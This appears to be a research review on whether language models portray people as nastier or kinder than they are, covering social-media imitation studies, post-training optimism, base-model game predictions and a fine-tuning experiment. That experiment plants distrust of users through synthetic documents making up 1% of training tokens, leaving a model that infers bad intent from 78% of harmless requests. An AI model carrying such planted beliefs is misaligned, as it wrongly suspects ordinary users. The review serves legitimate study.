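If models represent people as nastier than they are, their imitations of people should be too hostile. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to real posts in the style of particular users of X, Reddit's main politics forum and Bluesky, a site similar to X. They then trained software to tell the imitations from real replies. When the models had only a description of the user, the software was right at least 85% of the time. Giving the models examples of the user's writing and making other improvements lowered its accuracy to 70–80%, compared with 50% for chance.

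The toxicity score was among the most useful clues for telling the models' imitations from human replies on all three sites, though this alone doesn't show which were more toxic. According to an article that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, the imitations' toxicity was "consistently lower than authentic human replies across all three platforms". Part of the gap may exist because the models saw less of each conversation than the people had, and earlier comments often provoke hostile ones.

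*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) describes a similar bias in simulated group conversations, where models expressed more agreement, praise and optimism than people did.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulation was more toxic on average, scoring 0.143 against Voat's 0.119. The researchers had told some of the agents to be "moderately toxic", so the simulation's average partly reflects their instructions. The excess came from posts that opened a discussion, which scored 0.116 in the simulation and 0.031 on Voat. Simulated comments were milder than real ones. Hostility on Voat mostly appeared in replies, whereas simulated users were often hostile when they started a thread.

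Models may also exaggerate how much hostility depends on personality. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.18 for real users and −0.32 for simulated ones. The simulated users behaved more like a stereotype of a disagreeable person. But real people's behaviour also varies for reasons a simulation leaves out, which would weaken the real correlation.

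### The effect of post-training

Nearly all of these results come from models that have been through post-training, which rewards answers that people like. Raters may well prefer "most people would help you" to a grimmer answer, regardless of which is true. A post-trained model's optimism is therefore weak evidence about the text it learned from. Capraro and colleagues named both the training text and human feedback as possible causes of GPT-4's optimism, but could not tell which was responsible.

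A formula that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give for this kind of training makes the problem clearer:

probability after ∝ probability before × exp(reward / β)

Here β controls how far post-training may move the model from its starting point. With two possible answers, post-training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded one by a fixed amount. Suppose one base model, trained on harsh text, gives "most people would help" a probability of 25%, while another, trained on representative text, gives it 50%. If post-training multiplies the odds by nine for the first model and by three for the second, both end at 75%, and nobody could tell from the finished assistants' answers which one had learned from the harsher text.

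Differences between companies' models suggest that post-training matters a great deal. Developers train on much of the same web text, yet *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that the company behind a model explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size or generation does. Companies also choose and filter their text differently, so the training text could still contribute to these differences.

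Some distortions in the training text seem to survive post-training. The simulated groups in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* contained too many people with prestigious jobs, which the researchers trace to how disproportionately often books mention such jobs. A skew in how often text mentions cruelty could survive in the same way.

### What base models show

Researchers can avoid the problem by using base models, which nobody has trained to please. Pagan and colleagues found that base models' imitations of social media users were generally harder to detect than those of post-trained models.

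In the largest comparison, Shapira and colleagues had 120 pairs of models, each with a base version and a post-trained one, predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base version's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People in these games bluff and retaliate, but Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models predict the behaviour that people approve of.

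The post-trained versions did better in one-round games, by 57 pairs to 14. Their predictions in those games were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium. Post-training therefore can't simply make models expect more kindness everywhere. It may push them toward textbook answers, which are sometimes kind and sometimes selfish.

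These results don't show whether base models portray people as meaner than they are, because a correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too low overall. A model that underestimated cooperation by 20 points in every situation could still have a perfect correlation with people's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues' data already include each model's predicted probabilities, so comparing the average prediction with how often people actually cooperated, separately for base and post-trained models, could answer part of the question.

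### A test that would separate the causes

A full test would vary the text and the post-training independently. Developers could train one base model on ordinary web text and another on text in which stories of people helping, cheating and hurting each other appear about as often as those acts occur. Both models would then go through identical post-training. At each stage, researchers would ask the models to predict the results of experiments that had never appeared online. The table gives invented results for an experiment in which 50% of people help a stranger.

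| Predicted share who help | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38% | 60% |
| Rebalanced text | 49% | 66% |

In this example, training on ordinary web text makes the base model 12 points too pessimistic about people, and post-training then leaves it 10 points too optimistic. Anyone who tested only the finished assistant would wrongly conclude that web text makes people look better than they are.

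In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) showed that text about people can cause such beliefs. (This Kumar did not work on the Reddit studies.) They used an AI to write four sets of documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI assistants, changing only the users' motives. For example, researchers use AI to review the literature to help their colleagues in one set and to mislead funders in another. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, on each set.

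The model copy trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intentions from 78% of ordinary, harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. It also rated the world as less good and less safe. Beliefs shifted even when these documents made up only 1% of the training tokens.

In a trust game with $10 to send, this copy sent an average of $0.08 to a person who had exploited ten earlier players, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so its distrust was aimed at people rather than at bad odds. Other results were less consistent. When there was no record, the copy that had read about helpful users and the copy that had read about exploitative users both sent more than the original model. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the copy that had read about exploitative users sent less than the one that had read about helpful users ($1.1 against $3.4),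 but predicted a slightly higher return ($13.2 against $12.6).

The experiment doesn't show that web text has had this effect on existing models. Its documents contain explicit claims about what most users want, whereas an insult in a forum isn't a claim about most people. The documents also came at the end of training, when text may have more influence. News and commentary about human wickedness are more like the experiment's documents than hostile posts are, so calm descriptions of cruelty may affect a model's beliefs more than cruel text does.

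### Whether a model can correct the skew itself

The web also contains research showing that online talk is unrepresentative, including surveys in which people report being about as hostile offline as online. A model could in principle use this research to give less weight to the angry threads in its training data, but it can predict both the research and the threads well without combining what it has learned from them.

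Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models often contain more information about people than they use when playing individuals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error was 21.3 points when it played the games as one person after another, but 5.4 when it described the population. Most of the general-purpose models showed a similar improvement. Asking a model what share of people would cheat may therefore produce a better answer than asking it to act out a stranger's decision.

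A model may still misjudge people even if the relevant research was available when it was trained. Capraro and colleagues repeated their analysis using only papers that were online before 2021, which GPT-4 could have seen in training, and it still overestimated generosity. Telling a model that its training text was misleading may not correct it either. Kumar and colleagues told their fine-tuned models that they had learned from false information, but the models' estimates of users' motives still differed depending on the text they had been trained on. Corrections can also fail to change people's attitudes, as Americans who learned how few Reddit accounts are toxic did not become more trusting of others.

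Evidence about a particular person may work better. When Huang and colleagues gave the nine commercial models a person's earlier rounds of the dictator game, the models' errors in predicting the next round fell from 25.8 points to between 1.6 and 8.6. Much of this improvement probably comes from assuming that people will repeat themselves, but that is a reasonable way to judge someone. A strong enough initial assumption can still limit the effect of such evidence. When Kumar and colleagues' most distrustful model was given a user's earlier requests, its assessment changed less than those of the other models.
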